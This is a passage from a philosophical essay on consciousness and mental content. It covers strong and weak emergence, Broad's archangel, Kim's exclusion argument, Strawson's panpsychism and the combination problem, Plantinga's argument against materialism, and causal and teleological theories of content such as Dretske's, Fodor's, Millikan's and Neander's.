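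Liquidity is a more realistic case. A liquid, roughly speaking, keeps the same volume while flowing to fit its container. Water molecules attract one another, and in ice this attraction holds them in a fixed lattice. As the ice warms, the molecules jostle harder, until they can break away from their neighbours and slide past them. At ordinary temperatures most don't have enough energy to escape altogether, as they do in steam. Molecules that stay close together but slide past one another will run to the bottom of a jug and take its shape. So a person who had never seen a liquid, but knew how these molecules behave, could deduce that water flows. No single molecule is liquid, but we don't need a special law to explain why water is.

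Weak emergence helps materialists because it shows how a few simple laws can produce things that look irreducible at first sight. Chalmers thinks strong emergence would count against materialism, because a property that nobody could deduce from physics would need basic laws of its own.

### Broad's archangel

Broad described strong emergence long before it had that name. He belonged to a group now usually called the British emergentists, whose ideas go back to John Stuart Mill in the 1840s. Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, contrasts a clock with silver chloride. A man who has never seen a clock can predict how one will behave if he knows how its springs and wheels fit together, because he can learn the laws of mechanics from other things. But as far as anyone knew in 1925, a chemist who had studied silver, chlorine and all their other compounds could still learn the properties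 of silver chloride only by examining some.

Broad accepted that the properties of silver and chlorine completely determine those of silver chloride, in the sense that the same elements in the same arrangement always produce the same result. He did not think that anything extra entered the compound. This separated him from vitalists who thought living bodies contained a special ingredient. He considered their theory very unsatisfactory and pointed out that no one had ever moved this ingredient from a living man to a corpse. He thought that a general rule from which to deduce the compound's properties might be missing.

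He argued that people forget how much they rely on such rules. If one tap puts ten litres a minute into a tank and another puts in five, it does not follow logically that together they will put in fifteen. They may share a pipe, for example, so that each runs more slowly when both are open. We can predict the total only because we have learned from experience how such things combine.

Critics soon objected that the laws of motion also rest on experience, so Broad had no reason to treat mechanics and chemistry differently. This objection seems to miss his point, because he had said himself that no law of combination can be known by logic alone. He was distinguishing between rules that people can learn from one kind of system and apply to another, and rules that they can learn only by observing the kind of system in question.

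Broad called a rule of the latter sort a trans-ordinal law. It links one level of organisation to the next by stating that whenever parts of a certain kind combine in a certain way, the whole has a certain new property. It is not a special case of a more general law, and we cannot derive it from the laws that hold among the parts. We can only discover and accept it. The philosopher Samuel Alexander, another member of the group, said we should accept emergent qualities with "natural piety", a phrase that hurt the movement's reputation.

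Broad was unsure whether chemistry needed such laws, but he was sure that smells did. He imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and see the structure of atoms, and he supposed, for the sake of argument, that all of chemistry follows from the behaviour of charged particles. The archangel could then deduce that an electric discharge makes nitrogen and hydrogen combine into ammonia, that ammonia has three hydrogen atoms to each nitrogen atom, and that it is a gas that dissolves readily in water. He could even predict what ammonia would do to the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it. But unless he had smelled ammonia, or someone had told him, he could not know that these changes came with any smell at all, let alone the particular smell of ammonia.

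The archangel example resembles the Mary example, which came more than fifty years later, and the same replies apply. Lewis would say that the archangel lacks an ability, and Loar or Balog would say that he lacks a concept. If either reply is right, the example doesn't prove that there are any trans-ordinal laws, though Broad concluded that there must be at least one for each basic kind of sensory quality, such as colour, smell or felt temperature.

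### After quantum mechanics

Two years after Broad's book, the physicists Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to calculate why two hydrogen atoms form a molecule. As the atoms approach each other, their total energy falls to a minimum and then rises steeply if they get any closer. Being bonded consists in settling at the distance where the energy is lowest, so that it takes energy to pull the atoms apart. The calculation gave only a rough value for the strength of the bond, but it used the same laws that govern electrons everywhere, with no special law for hydrogen molecules.

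In an influential 1992 paper, the philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued that advances like this one ended British emergentism. He thought the view was coherent, since there could have been forces that appear only when matter reaches a certain arrangement, such as that of a living cell, but the evidence is that there are none. He held that chemical and biological properties are not emergent in Broad's sense, and neither are mental properties that we can define by their functional role. This leaves open whether feelings are emergent.

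Hilbert and Sartenaer (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, dispute McLaughlin's history. They show that philosophers attacked emergentism from the start, on philosophical grounds, as incoherent or mystical. They found no text from the period that treats quantum mechanics as a refutation of it. Several founders of quantum mechanics were quite friendly to emergence, and Niels Bohr thought that biologists had to take the existence of life as an elementary fact. Their evidence about what people thought at the time is persuasive. But McLaughlin also claims that emergentism about chemistry and life is *false*. That claim matters more here, and Hilbert and Sartenaer choose not to contest it.

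Chemistry has not reduced to physics quite as neatly as McLaughlin's account suggests. Broad himself mentions acetone and propionaldehyde, which contain carbon, hydrogen and oxygen in the same proportions but in different arrangements. Scerri (2024), in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure*, describes the long-standing problem that compounds with the same formula but different structures also have the same Hamiltonian, the mathematical expression from which quantum mechanics calculates how a system behaves. Strictly speaking, the theory does not yield one structure instead of the other, so chemists have to supply it. Some philosophers of chemistry take this as a sign that molecular structure is emergent.

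Even so, molecular structure is a poor parallel for smell. Chalmers distinguishes low-level laws from low-level facts. Perhaps nobody could deduce from the laws alone which molecules exist, but someone who also knew where every atom was probably could. Broad's archangel can see how the atoms in a bottle of acetone are arranged, but he still doesn't know what acetone smells like.

Chalmers concludes that consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. Critics may find it suspicious that the one property we can't derive from physics is also the one we know by having it, since the theory of phenomenal concepts predicts this. Chalmers would reply that we should also expect this if experience really is different from everything else.

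### Weak or strong?

An emergentist about experience seems to face a dilemma. If experience is weakly emergent, the facts about it can in principle be derived from physical facts, and the emergentist should at least be able to sketch the derivation. Levine and Chalmers argue that no such derivation is possible. They may be wrong, but saying that experience "emerges from complexity" doesn't answer them, because liquidity stopped being mysterious when it was derived from physical facts. If experience is strongly emergent, no derivation is needed, but there must be basic laws connecting brain states with experiences.

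Searle tried to avoid this choice. For decades he compared consciousness with liquidity, holding that neurons cause consciousness just as molecules cause water to be liquid. His view sounds like weak emergence, because he considered consciousness a higher-level feature of the brain, not a separate thing the brain produces, and denied that it had any causal powers that interactions among neurons could not explain.

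However, Searle also insisted that nobody can reduce consciousness to the firing of neurons, because a pain exists only if someone feels it. He did not think this was a deep problem. He said we could redefine "pain" to leave out the feeling, as scientists did with "heat", but we would lose what interests us about pain. This is a good account of why we don't redefine the word, but it doesn't explain how the feeling arises, whereas the account of sliding molecules does explain how a liquid flows.

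Searle answered this too, pointing out that not every scientific explanation shows that things had to be as they are. His example was gravity, which Levine had also considered. The link between neurons and pain may well be similar. But people accept the law of gravity without a further explanation because they take it to be basic, or close to it. If the link between neurons and pain is like that, Searle's view looks like strong emergence, and the comparison with liquidity no longer helps him.

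Chalmers accepts strong emergence openly. The basic psychophysical laws that he believes in do much the same work as Broad's trans-ordinal laws.

More surprisingly, Levine now leans the same way. According to Closer To Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, he wrote in 2019 that he "strongly incline[s]" towards strong emergentism, and he now thinks a zombie world is possible, though the laws of our world exclude it. On this view, physical and computational facts can explain much of the structure of experience, including which colours look alike, but it may be a brute fact that a certain physical structure comes with redness and not greenness. In 1983 Levine had said that it would be odd for the feel of pain to be a brute fact, since it occurs only in highly organised systems, but he now seems to accept that oddity.

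Many philosophers deny that strong emergentism is a form of materialism. If materialism means that the physical facts fix all the mental ones, they are right, because strong emergentism needs extra laws to fix some of the mental facts. A strong emergentist can still deny that there are souls and say that only physical things exist, some of which have non-physical properties. Whether the view counts as materialism also depends on what one counts as physical. Giannotti notes in *Powerful Qualities for Strongly Emergent Mental Properties* that some emergentists define strongly emergent properties by their new causal powers, which does not by itself guarantee that the properties are non-physical. If a new force appeared in brains, physicists might add it to their list of physical forces, but it would not obviously explain why anything hurts.

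### Can emergent properties cause anything?

Kim developed a version of the causal argument for materialism that is directed at emergentists. Suppose that a headache emerges from a brain state, N, and makes someone want an aspirin. The desire must also emerge from a brain state, N*. It seems that the headache can cause the desire only by causing N*, so a higher-level property would have to act downwards on the neurons. But if every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, then N* already has one, presumably N, and the headache seems to have no role left in causing it.

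Kim saw only three ways out. The headache might be identical to N, or reducible to it, in which case it isn't emergent in any interesting sense. It might have no effects. Or the physical causes might not be sufficient, in which case physics is incomplete. He thought emergentists wanted to reject all three options, which they could not consistently do. Hilbert and Sartenaer point out that the American philosopher Stephen Pepper set out much the same dilemma in 1926 and, like Kim, chose reductive materialism.

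Strong emergentists can coherently answer Kim's argument, but only by denying causal closure. Chalmers sees nothing contradictory in downward causation, which would require laws by which certain complex arrangements of matter have effects that the ordinary laws would not lead us to expect. He thinks it is most likely to be found in quantum mechanics. On some interpretations, a quantum system evolves smoothly until a "measurement" makes it jump, and one proposal is that consciousness causes the jump. Chalmers doesn't claim to know that downward causation occurs.

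A strong emergentist who keeps causal closure can accept emergent qualities without emergent behaviour. Experiences would then arise according to psychophysical laws but have no effects. This is epiphenomenalism, which makes it hard to explain why people say that their heads hurt, since the pain would not cause them to say it.

The philosopher Jessica Wilson replies on behalf of weak emergence by appealing to the powers that properties give to things. In an example that Yablo made famous, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet tile. Being scarlet and being red both give the tile the power to make this pigeon peck, but this is a single power, so the two properties don't compete to cause the peck or cause it twice over. They are still different properties, because being scarlet also gives the tile powers that being red does not, such as the power to attract a pigeon that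 pecks only at scarlet.

Wilson says that a weakly emergent property has some, but not all, of the powers of the physical state that realises it. If a brain state N realises a headache, the headache might share N's power to make someone reach for the aspirin but lack N's power to produce a particular trace on a brain scan. The headache would then be distinct from N and still have real effects, and those effects would not need two sufficient causes. A strongly emergent property has at least one power that its physical basis lacks. Wilson regards this as coherent too, although it conflicts with the causal closure of the physical.

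This seems to answer Kim's charge that there is no room between reduction and dualism. It helps less with the original problem of how physical systems come to have mental qualities. Wilson's account of weak emergence lets a headache have effects by counting its causal powers among the physical ones, but opponents of materialism doubt that how a headache feels consists in its causal powers. Anyone who thinks zombies are conceivable will say that a zombie's brain state has all the same powers and no feeling.

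### Strawson's argument

Some philosophers think that strong emergence is worse than mysterious. Strawson (2006), in *Realistic Monism*, argues that it makes no sense, and that materialists who take experience seriously must therefore believe that some of the basic constituents of matter have experience. The British philosopher Galen Strawson calls himself a physicalist, though few other physicalists would agree. His argument goes roughly like this:

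1. Experience is real.
2. Everything real and concrete is physical.
3. So when physical things come together in the way that they do in a brain, they constitute experience, with nothing non-physical added.
4. Experience cannot emerge from things that are wholly non-experiential.
5. So at least some of the basic constituents of the physical world are experiential.

Strawson's crucial premise is that experience cannot emerge from what is wholly non-experiential. He accepts that water molecules can make a liquid and that eleven people can make a cricket team, because in both cases we can see how. With liquidity, we start with facts about shape, size, charge and motion and end with facts of the same sort. But he thinks that if Y emerges from X alone, there must be something about X that accounts for Y. Otherwise the emergence is "brute", which he says would make it unintelligible "even to God",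 not just to humans.

To show how large the step is, Strawson compares it with getting extended objects from things that have no size. He thinks that no number of mathematical points could add up to something with length. Some physicists would not find this kind of emergence absurd. Strawson admits that he knows almost nothing about whether space itself could emerge from something non-spatial, and says he is relying on intuition here. Since he also says that the division between experience and everything else is the most fundamental in nature, the comparison probably won't persuade anyone who doesn't already agree.

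Nagel had argued similarly in 1979. He reasoned that organisms consist entirely of matter, and that their mental properties are real but do not follow from their physical properties alone. He also held that a complex system has no truly emergent properties, because all its properties must derive from those of its constituents and how they combine. He concluded that the constituents must have some nonphysical properties from which mental properties follow. As with his later demand for upward entailment, Nagel wanted the connection between parts and whole to be necessary, not just regular.

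A natural compromise is to say that matter is "proto-experiential", meaning that it has no experience itself but is suited to producing it. Strawson thinks this only renames the problem. If matter is suited to producing experience, something about it makes it suitable, and he does not see how wholly non-experiential matter could have such a feature. His objection depends on the same intuition as before.

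### Replies to Strawson

Strawson's article appeared in the 2006 book *Consciousness and Its Place in Nature* (also the title of a paper by Chalmers) with seventeen commentaries, nearly all hostile to panpsychism. In the book, Jackson suggested that, under fundamental laws of nature, complex arrangements of non-conscious matter might give rise to consciousness. Leopold Stubenberg, reviewing the book, wonders whether this is anything more than brute emergence under another name.

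If mental qualities emerge from matter that has none, their emergence is probably brute, meaning that nothing further explains it, but that may not be a serious objection. Strawson says that brute emergence would be a miracle every time it happened, and on the definition he uses, a miracle violates a law of nature. But if it is a basic law that experience appears whenever matter reaches a certain arrangement, its appearance follows a law and is not a miracle. Strawson can reply that experience then comes from matter and an additional law, not from matter alone. A strong emergentist can agree, and stop calling the view physicalism. Strawson also allows that the basic constituents of matter may have their properties for no further reason, so he needs to explain why basic laws about larger systems can't be brute as well.

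McGinn and the philosopher Fiona Macpherson asked why experience must emerge from anything, since it might be a fundamental property that attaches to brains when they become complex enough. This suggestion rejects what the philosopher Sam Coleman called "smallism", the assumption that facts about the smallest things determine all other facts. Strawson replied that he could assume smallism because the materialists he was addressing accept it.

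Other commentators thought that Strawson was too confident about what is impossible. The British philosopher Peter Simons said that we don't know enough to see how experience emerges, and that it would be presumptuous to infer that it can't. Rosenthal expected that once scientists know the relevant laws, the emergence of experience may seem no stranger than that of liquidity. Their caution is reasonable, but Rosenthal doesn't indicate what such laws would look like, and a law that only stated a correlation between physical states and experience would leave Levine's explanatory gap open.

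Stoljar's objection is stronger because it uses Strawson's own premises. Strawson holds that we learn from physics only about the structure of matter and nothing about what matter is like in itself, so for all we know, matter is experiential. But he also claims to know that non-experiential matter *could not* produce experience, whatever it is like in itself. If we are as ignorant of the nature of matter as he says, it is hard to see how we could know that. Strawson might reply that it is enough to know that the matter is non-experiential, but that is true only if the intuition that experience cannot emerge from such matter is beyond doubt.

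### Panpsychism and the combination problem

Strawson's argument strictly shows only that *some* basic constituents of matter have experience. He thinks it would be very strange if some had it and others didn't, so he concludes that they all do, a view called panpsychism. This does not imply that stones or tables feel anything. A stone might be made of things that have experience without having any itself, just as a crowd is made of people but is not a person.

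The positive case for panpsychism relies on the idea that physics leaves out the inner nature of matter. The physicist Arthur Eddington said that what we learn about an atom from physics amounts to a set of readings on instrument dials. For our own brains, we also know something about what lies behind the readings, and it is conscious. Eddington thought it "rather silly" to assume that what lies behind the other readings is incompatible with thought, and then to wonder where thought comes from. Many panpsychists also hope to escape Kim's argument this way, because if experience is the inner nature of what physicists describe from outside, it doesn't compete with physical causes.

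Critics have questioned whether matter has an inner nature beyond what physics describes. The American philosopher William Lycan suggested that a particle's relations to other things may exhaust its nature, and Rosenthal suggested that physics already tells us about more than structure when it describes mass, spin and charge. Even if matter does have an inner nature, our evidence about it comes from brains, which are a tiny and unusual sample of matter. McGinn also asked why we need such big brains if particles have experiences without them.

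The most serious difficulty for panpsychists is the combination problem, which is explaining how the experiences of many small things make up the experience of one large thing. William James described it in 1890 by imagining twelve men who are each given one word of a sentence. However close together the men stand, and however hard each thinks of his own word, nobody thinks of the whole sentence. It is similarly unclear how the tiny experiences of billions of particles would make up one person's experience of a toothache.

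If each particle is a subject, meaning something that has experiences, panpsychists need to explain how subjects can combine to form another subject. They also need to explain why a toothache doesn't feel like billions of separate experiences, and how experiences of one kind could add up to an experience of another. Goff, who later became one of the best-known defenders of panpsychism, argued in his 2006 commentary that the emergence of human experience from the experience of particles would be brute, and arguably "just as unintelligible" as its emergence from matter with no experience at all.

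Opponents of materialism can hardly dismiss this objection, because it has the same form as their own argument. It seems conceivable that every particle in someone's head has a faint experience while the person has none. Facts about the particles' experiences don't appear to entail facts about the person's, just as facts about C-fibres don't appear to entail facts about pain. Stubenberg thinks such worries are the most serious threat to panpsychism, because realistic physicalists no longer have a reason to adopt it if it can't explain human experience.

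Strawson answers that a few kinds of particle combine to make things with widely varied physical properties, so we should expect similar variety from combinations of experience. This helps explain why experience is varied, but not how it is divided among subjects. Physical things combine through relations such as closeness or attraction, and nobody has identified a relation that obviously turns two subjects into one. Coleman proposed that experience at the bottom level can exist without anyone who has it, which avoids having to combine subjects. But many people can't make sense of a pain that nobody feels. Some panpsychists now say that the large subject emerges by a basic law, and others that the whole universe is the basic subject. If a new law is acceptable here, it is not clear why materialists or dualists should not have used one in the first place. If the universe is the basic subject,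 we need to explain how it divides into separate people.

Panpsychism might still be a small advance. It treats the first of our two original questions, "Why is there any feeling?", as needing no answer, because feeling was always there. It leaves the second, "Why this feeling?", open and raises the new question of why the feeling belongs to this person. Whether that is progress depends on how much one minds attributing experience to electrons without any independent evidence of it. In *Notes on consciousness. (X) Why I am not a panpsychist*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette doubts that the gain justifies this. He objects that Goff argues by elimination, concluding that panpsychism must be true because materialism and dualism fail, and adds that Goff himself admits the combination problem is unsolved.

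### Goff and Veit in 2026

The dispute continued in February 2026, when the philosopher Walter Veit replied to Goff on his blog and the two argued in the comments for five days. Veit had already compared panpsychism to snake oil and creationism in the titles of earlier essays. In *Is Consciousness Everywhere*, Veit (2026) says nobody should have expected scientists to completely solve consciousness in fifty years, since they do not yet fully understand a single neuron.

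*My Debate With Philip Goff* (Veit, 2026) reproduces Goff's opening comment from February. Goff says he doesn't think people are infallible about their own experiences, or that they know from their own case what consciousness is like in every creature. He asks Veit only to consider a variant of the Mary thought experiment, in which Mary is a neuroscientist blind from birth. Goff says she will never know what it is like to see red.

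Veit replied that she could learn something about the experience, and that people who study bats have a better idea than most of us of what it is like to be one. Goff agreed that she could learn a lot about the structure of colour experience, but asked whether she would know what red itself is like. Their exchange was close to the disagreement between Tononi's group and its critics about whether the similarities among colours are enough to say what red is.

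Veit also posed a dilemma for Goff. If physics never explains what things are like in themselves, then it has not really explained non-conscious phenomena either, and consciousness is not special. If science sometimes explains the fundamental nature of things, then it may do so for consciousness. Goff could reply that physics does leave out the inner nature of rust, but nobody minds because we only wanted to know what rust does. With seeing red, we also want to know what it is like. This is a fair answer, but it brings us back to the contrast between heat and pain, which a dualist or a strong emergentist can explain without attributing experience to electrons.

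Experiments seem unlikely to settle the matter. Goff (2018) pointed out in *The Problem with Materialism and the Explanatory Power of Panpsychism* that panpsychists can accept the same data about the brain as materialists and dualists, and say that consciousness is what the physical states are like in themselves. Veit thinks that materialism follows from our best science. The blog post *Heaven Save Us from Metaphysics in Denial* answered that going from a successful scientific model to a claim about what exists is always a philosophical step. That seems right, and it applies to Veit's materialism as much as to Goff's panpsychism.

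Veit reports that there was no real winner. Goff's example challenges both materialism and his own panpsychism. Suppose panpsychism is true, and the blind neuroscientist somehow learns what it is like to be every particle in a sighted person's brain. Unless someone solves the combination problem, she still can't work out what a tomato looks like to that person.

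## How can a physical state be about something?

Someone who solved the combination problem would have shown how the experiences of particles add up to an experience such as seeing a tomato. They would still have to explain how a person can believe that tomatoes are cheap in August, or that the Romans never ate them. Both beliefs are partly about tomatoes the person has never seen.

Many physical things are, in a sense, about something. The printed word "Paris" is about Paris, and a red line on a map may be about a road. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that pictures, signposts and words seem to get their aboutness from the minds that produce them. Philosophers call this derived content. If nobody had ever used the word "Paris", those marks would just be ink. Not all content can be derived, because people need thoughts of their own before they can give words content. So some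 states must have original content, which nobody gives them, and materialists have to explain how a physical state could have it.

### Plantinga's argument

Plantinga argues in *Against Materialism* (2006) that no physical state could. By materialism he means the claim that human beings are material objects, and his argument goes roughly like this:

1. If materialism is true, a belief is a long-lasting event or structure in someone's nervous system.
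2. Such an event has neurophysiological properties, such as how many neurons take part, how they connect and how fast they fire.
3. A belief also has a content, which is the proposition that the person believes. The belief is true if that proposition is true.
4. Physical activity among neurons cannot give anything a content.
5. So no neural event is a belief.
6. People have beliefs, so materialism is false.

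Plantinga bases step 4 on Leibniz's mill. He says that however precisely we measured the neurons, we would find no sign that their firing was the belief that Marcel Proust is a subtler writer than Louis L'Amour, rather than the belief that L'Amour is the most widely published author from Jamestown, North Dakota. In his view, we would find no sign that the firing was about anything at all.

Plantinga also argues upwards from the smallest parts. Electrons and quarks can't believe or doubt anything. If physical interaction among things that can't think never produces a thinker, then protons can't think, and neither can atoms, molecules, cells or brains. Nobody would accept the same reasoning about liquidity, so Plantinga needs to show that thought is different from liquidity.

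Plantinga thinks we can see, at least to some degree, that neurons couldn't come to have content, just as we can see that the number seven couldn't weigh five pounds. This is a stronger claim than that nobody can see how neurons come to have content, which a materialist may admit. Plantinga doesn't know how light on the retina produces an electrical signal, and he can't see how a conjuror gets the pea under the middle shell, but he has no doubt that both happen.

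Failing to see that something is possible is different from seeing that it is impossible, but it is hard to tell from the inside which one is doing. Plantinga knows that people can mistake the first for the second, though he thinks the mistake is not very likely. History suggests it is more likely than he thinks. In the fourth century the Christian writer Lactantius thought it plainly absurd that people could live on the far side of the earth, with their feet above their heads.

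The comparison with the number seven also makes the argument look stronger than it is. A number has no weight because weight is the pull of gravity on a mass, and numbers have no mass. Plantinga gives no similar reason why neurons have no content. He also thinks it is obviously impossible for a set whose only member is an elephant to be a proposition, though he notes that David Lewis thought some such sets were propositions. Lewis may have been wrong, but he understood the question very well and did not see the impossibility.

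The argument's main weakness is that step 2 includes only properties of the neurons and their connections with one another. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared mental content to sunburn. Two patches of red skin could match molecule for molecule although only one was sunburn, because only one was caused by the sun. Sunburn is still physical, even though examining the skin wouldn't reveal which patch was which. Similarly, if a belief is about Proust because of how it is connected with Proust and his books, a visitor who never leaves the mill will not find out what it is about. The comparison shows that step 4 needs more support than the observation that nothing inside the head looks like content, though it doesn't show that content is a relation to things outside the head.

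### Is a thinking soul any easier to understand?

The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen believes in God but thinks that human beings are material. In a passage that Plantinga quotes, he agrees that it is mysterious how a physical thing could think, but replies that it is just as mysterious how a non-physical thing could. The mystery is easier to notice in the physical case only because we can picture what goes on inside a physical thing and see no connection with thought, whereas we cannot picture a non-physical thing at all.

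To show what a dualist would need, van Inwagen (1995), in *Dualism and Materialism*, imagines that we know Bill to be either the Pope or the Patriarch of Constantinople. We also know that Bill attends a Christian Reformed church every Sunday. It is very hard to see why the Patriarch would do that, but this gives us no reason to think that Bill is the Pope, because it is just as hard to see why the Pope would. Similarly, the difficulty of seeing how a material thing could think favours dualism only if it is significantly easier to see how an immaterial thing could. (Van Inwagen was writing about sensory experience, but the logic is the same for belief.)

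Plantinga answers that whether we can picture something is irrelevant. Nobody can picture a thousand-sided figure clearly enough to distinguish it from a hundred-sided one, but nobody doubts that there could be such a figure. He thinks the difference is that a brain would have to think by means of its parts, whereas a soul has no parts. It would be a mistake to ask how an electron comes to have a negative charge because, according to current physics, electrons aren't made of anything else that could produce the charge. It is a basic property. In the same way, he says, thinking is a basic activity of a soul, and "There isn't any how about it."

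In a note, Plantinga considers the suggestion that if thinking can be basic to a soul, perhaps it can also be basic to a brain. He dismisses this as an appeal to magic, since neurons are supposed to be what enables a brain to think.

Bailey (2020), in *Magical Thinking*, calls a phenomenon magical to the extent that it is independent of the material world, and asks whether thinking is magical on the dualist's own view. If a human soul's thinking is magical, the dualist can't object when a materialist says that a living body's thinking is magical too. If a soul thinks partly because of what goes on in a brain, as Plantinga and many other dualists accept, a materialist can say that a person thinks partly because of what goes on in their brain. Bailey argues that the dualist is then worse off, because on the dualist's view activity in the parts of one thing has to produce thought in a different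 thing that shares none of those parts. He is writing for people who believe in God, and who therefore already accept that at least one being thinks without any mechanism.

The comparison with charge seems weak for another reason. Every electron has the same charge, and a few laws describe its effects. A person has a huge number of beliefs, which change from hour to hour, and a stroke can destroy some and leave the rest. Calling thinking a basic activity of the soul doesn't explain why the soul has these beliefs and not others.

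So van Inwagen seems to be right that dualists have no explanation of aboutness. This is a reply to anyone who prefers dualism because we can't see how neurons could have content. It is not a reply to Plantinga's stronger claim that neurons can't have content, because that could be true even if dualists can't explain how souls have it. The best reply to Plantinga would be an account of how a physical state comes to be about something.

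### The frog and the fly

Most materialist accounts of how a physical state can be about something start with simple animals. In 1959 the American scientist Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues reported that certain nerve fibres from a frog's eye respond strongly when a small dark object moves through the frog's field of view. Frogs snap at passing flies and at small pellets tossed past them, but a frog surrounded by dead flies will starve because the flies don't move.

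The firing of these fibres seems to mean something like "fly there", so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. But it might mean "small dark moving thing there", in which case the frog was right, or it might mean "fly or pellet there". If the firing is about whatever sets it off, its content includes flies, pellets and anything else that triggers it, so the frog can never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is an "or" statement.

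Beliefs can be false, so a theory of content must allow for error. A materialist theory must do this without relying on notions such as meaning or aboutness, which it is supposed to explain.

### Dretske on indication

The American philosopher Fred Dretske started from natural signs. Smoke indicates fire, and the height of a column of mercury indicates the temperature, because in normal conditions the sign doesn't occur without the thing it indicates. This relation exists whether or not anyone notices it.

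A state can't indicate something false, though. If a machine in a theatre is making the smoke, the smoke doesn't indicate fire. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske therefore held that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much petrol is in the tank, so it can misrepresent the amount when it sticks. The gauge gets its function from its designers, which makes its content derived. Dretske thought brain states could acquire functions through learning, without a designer.

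A blue jay that eats a monarch butterfly gets sick, because monarchs usually contain poison from the plants they ate as caterpillars. After that, the brain state that occurs when the jay sees a monarch makes it turn away. This state controls the jay's movements because it indicates monarchs, so indicating monarchs has become its function. If the jay later turns away from a viceroy, a different butterfly that looks much the same, it has mistaken the viceroy for a monarch.

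But perhaps the state's job is only to indicate a certain orange and black pattern, which both butterflies have. In a 1986 paper, Dretske replied to this sort of worry by considering an animal that can recognise an enemy by sight, sound or smell and can keep learning new ways to do so. No single clue is present every time, and the list of clues can always grow, so the enemy itself is the only thing that the state consistently goes with. This reply works fairly well for animals that learn a lot. It doesn't apply to the frog, whose response to small dark things is inborn, and Dretske did not think that such responses involved beliefs.

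He also discussed some marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets, an example Plantinga mentions too. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets point the bacteria downwards, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that harms them. If someone moved the bacteria to the southern hemisphere, the magnets would point them upwards and they would die. We might say that the magnets misrepresent where the safe water is, or that they correctly represent the direction of magnetic north. The facts about what the magnets indicate don't seem to settle which description is right.

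### Fodor on mice and shrews

Fodor tried to solve the disjunction problem without appealing to functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates the first version of his theory to 1987 and a refined one to 1990. He began with the idea that a mental symbol means *mouse* if mice cause it to occur. But a shrew glimpsed in poor light can also cause the symbol, so we need a reason to deny that it means *mouse or shrew*.

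Fodor's reason is that one of these causal links depends on the other. The reading notes in *meaning and mental representation 24* (2007) explain this by comparing two claims:

- If mice didn't cause the symbol, shrews wouldn't cause it.
- If shrews didn't cause the symbol, mice wouldn't cause it.

Shrews cause the symbol "mouse" only because they are easy to confuse with mice, so they would not cause it if mice didn't. Mice would still cause the symbol if shrews didn't, because someone who learned to tell the animals apart would still think "mouse" when she saw a mouse. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. On his view, the symbol is about mice because its links to other things depend on its link to mice, and when something else causes the symbol, the person is making a mistake.

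For the frog, the test seems to favour the content "small dark moving thing" rather than "fly". Flies set off the firing only because they are small, dark and moving. If all the flies in the pond turned white, they might no longer set it off, but pellets still would. On that reading, a frog that snaps at a pellet is not mistaken. Many people will accept this about frogs, but a critic can say that mice, too, cause our mouse symbol only because they look mousy, so our thought is about a mousy look. Fodor could answer, much as Dretske did, that people can also find out about mice from squeaks, droppings or a biologist's report, so their thoughts about mice don't depend on any one appearance.

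Critics also ask *why* the link with shrews depends on the link with mice. Fodor can't give the obvious answer, that the symbol means *mouse* and people sometimes mistake shrews for mice, because the dependence is supposed to explain the meaning. He could reply that he only has to describe a physical condition that is enough for meaning, whatever the reason it holds, and that may be all a materialist strictly needs. But until someone describes a brain mechanism that produces the dependence, it is hard to be sure that we can specify the dependence without assuming what the symbol means.

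### Millikan and Neander on functions

Other theories, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, hold that what a representation is about depends at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that use it. In the most influential versions, these functions come from natural selection. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only the pumping explains why there are hearts today. Pumping is therefore what hearts are *for*, even when a diseased heart fails to do it. If this is right, natural selection can set a standard that a physical thing fails to meet, without anyone intending it.

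The American philosopher Ruth Millikan looks at the mechanisms that use the frog's signal, which are those for snapping and swallowing. They exist because they got food into the stomachs of earlier frogs, and they did this only when there was food where the frog snapped. So Millikan concludes that the signal means there is frog food there. When a pellet triggers the signal, the signal is false. On her account, what a signal means doesn't depend on how often it is right. A beaver slaps the water with its tail when it senses danger, and nearby beavers dive. Most slaps may be false alarms, but a slap still means danger, because diving helped beavers only when there was danger. The bacteria's magnets represent water with little oxygen, because the bacteria need them to reach it, and in the southern hemisphere the magnets misrepresent where that water is.

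The philosopher Karen Neander looks at the mechanism that *produces* the signal, and draws much of her evidence from toads. The zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert found that toads hunt strips of cardboard that move lengthwise, as a worm does, but ignore the same strips when they move upright. Certain cells in the toad's midbrain respond in a similar way. Neander argues that when neuroscientists explain how toads catch prey, they say these cells detect a certain size, shape and motion, and that a theory of content should agree with the explanations scientists give. On her view, the frog's signal means that something small, dark and moving is there, so a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has wasted its effort but has not misperceived anything.

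For Neander, misrepresentation happens when the mechanism fails to do its job. Ewert found that toads with damage to a certain part of the brain would snap at almost anything that moved, including large objects that a healthy toad would avoid. On this view, such a toad represents a large thing as a small one.

Fodor objected that natural selection can't determine which of these contents the frog's state has. In a pond where nearly all small dark moving things are flies, and flies are food, a frog eats the same number of flies whichever of these it goes after. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* calls this the main objection to such theories, that functions aren't determinate enough to give mental states determinate contents. In a comment on the philosophy blog discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan wrote that none of the theories based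 on information or biological function picks out content as fine-grained as we take mental content to be.

The objection may not be a problem in the case of frogs. A frog never needs to distinguish flies from food, so there may be no fact about which of them its signal is about. But a person can believe there is a small dark moving thing on the window without believing it is a fly. Materialists can explain this by saying that people have more concepts and can do more with them. For example, a person who thinks the thing is a fly will expect it to buzz, and will change her mind if it turns out to be a speck of soot on a thread.

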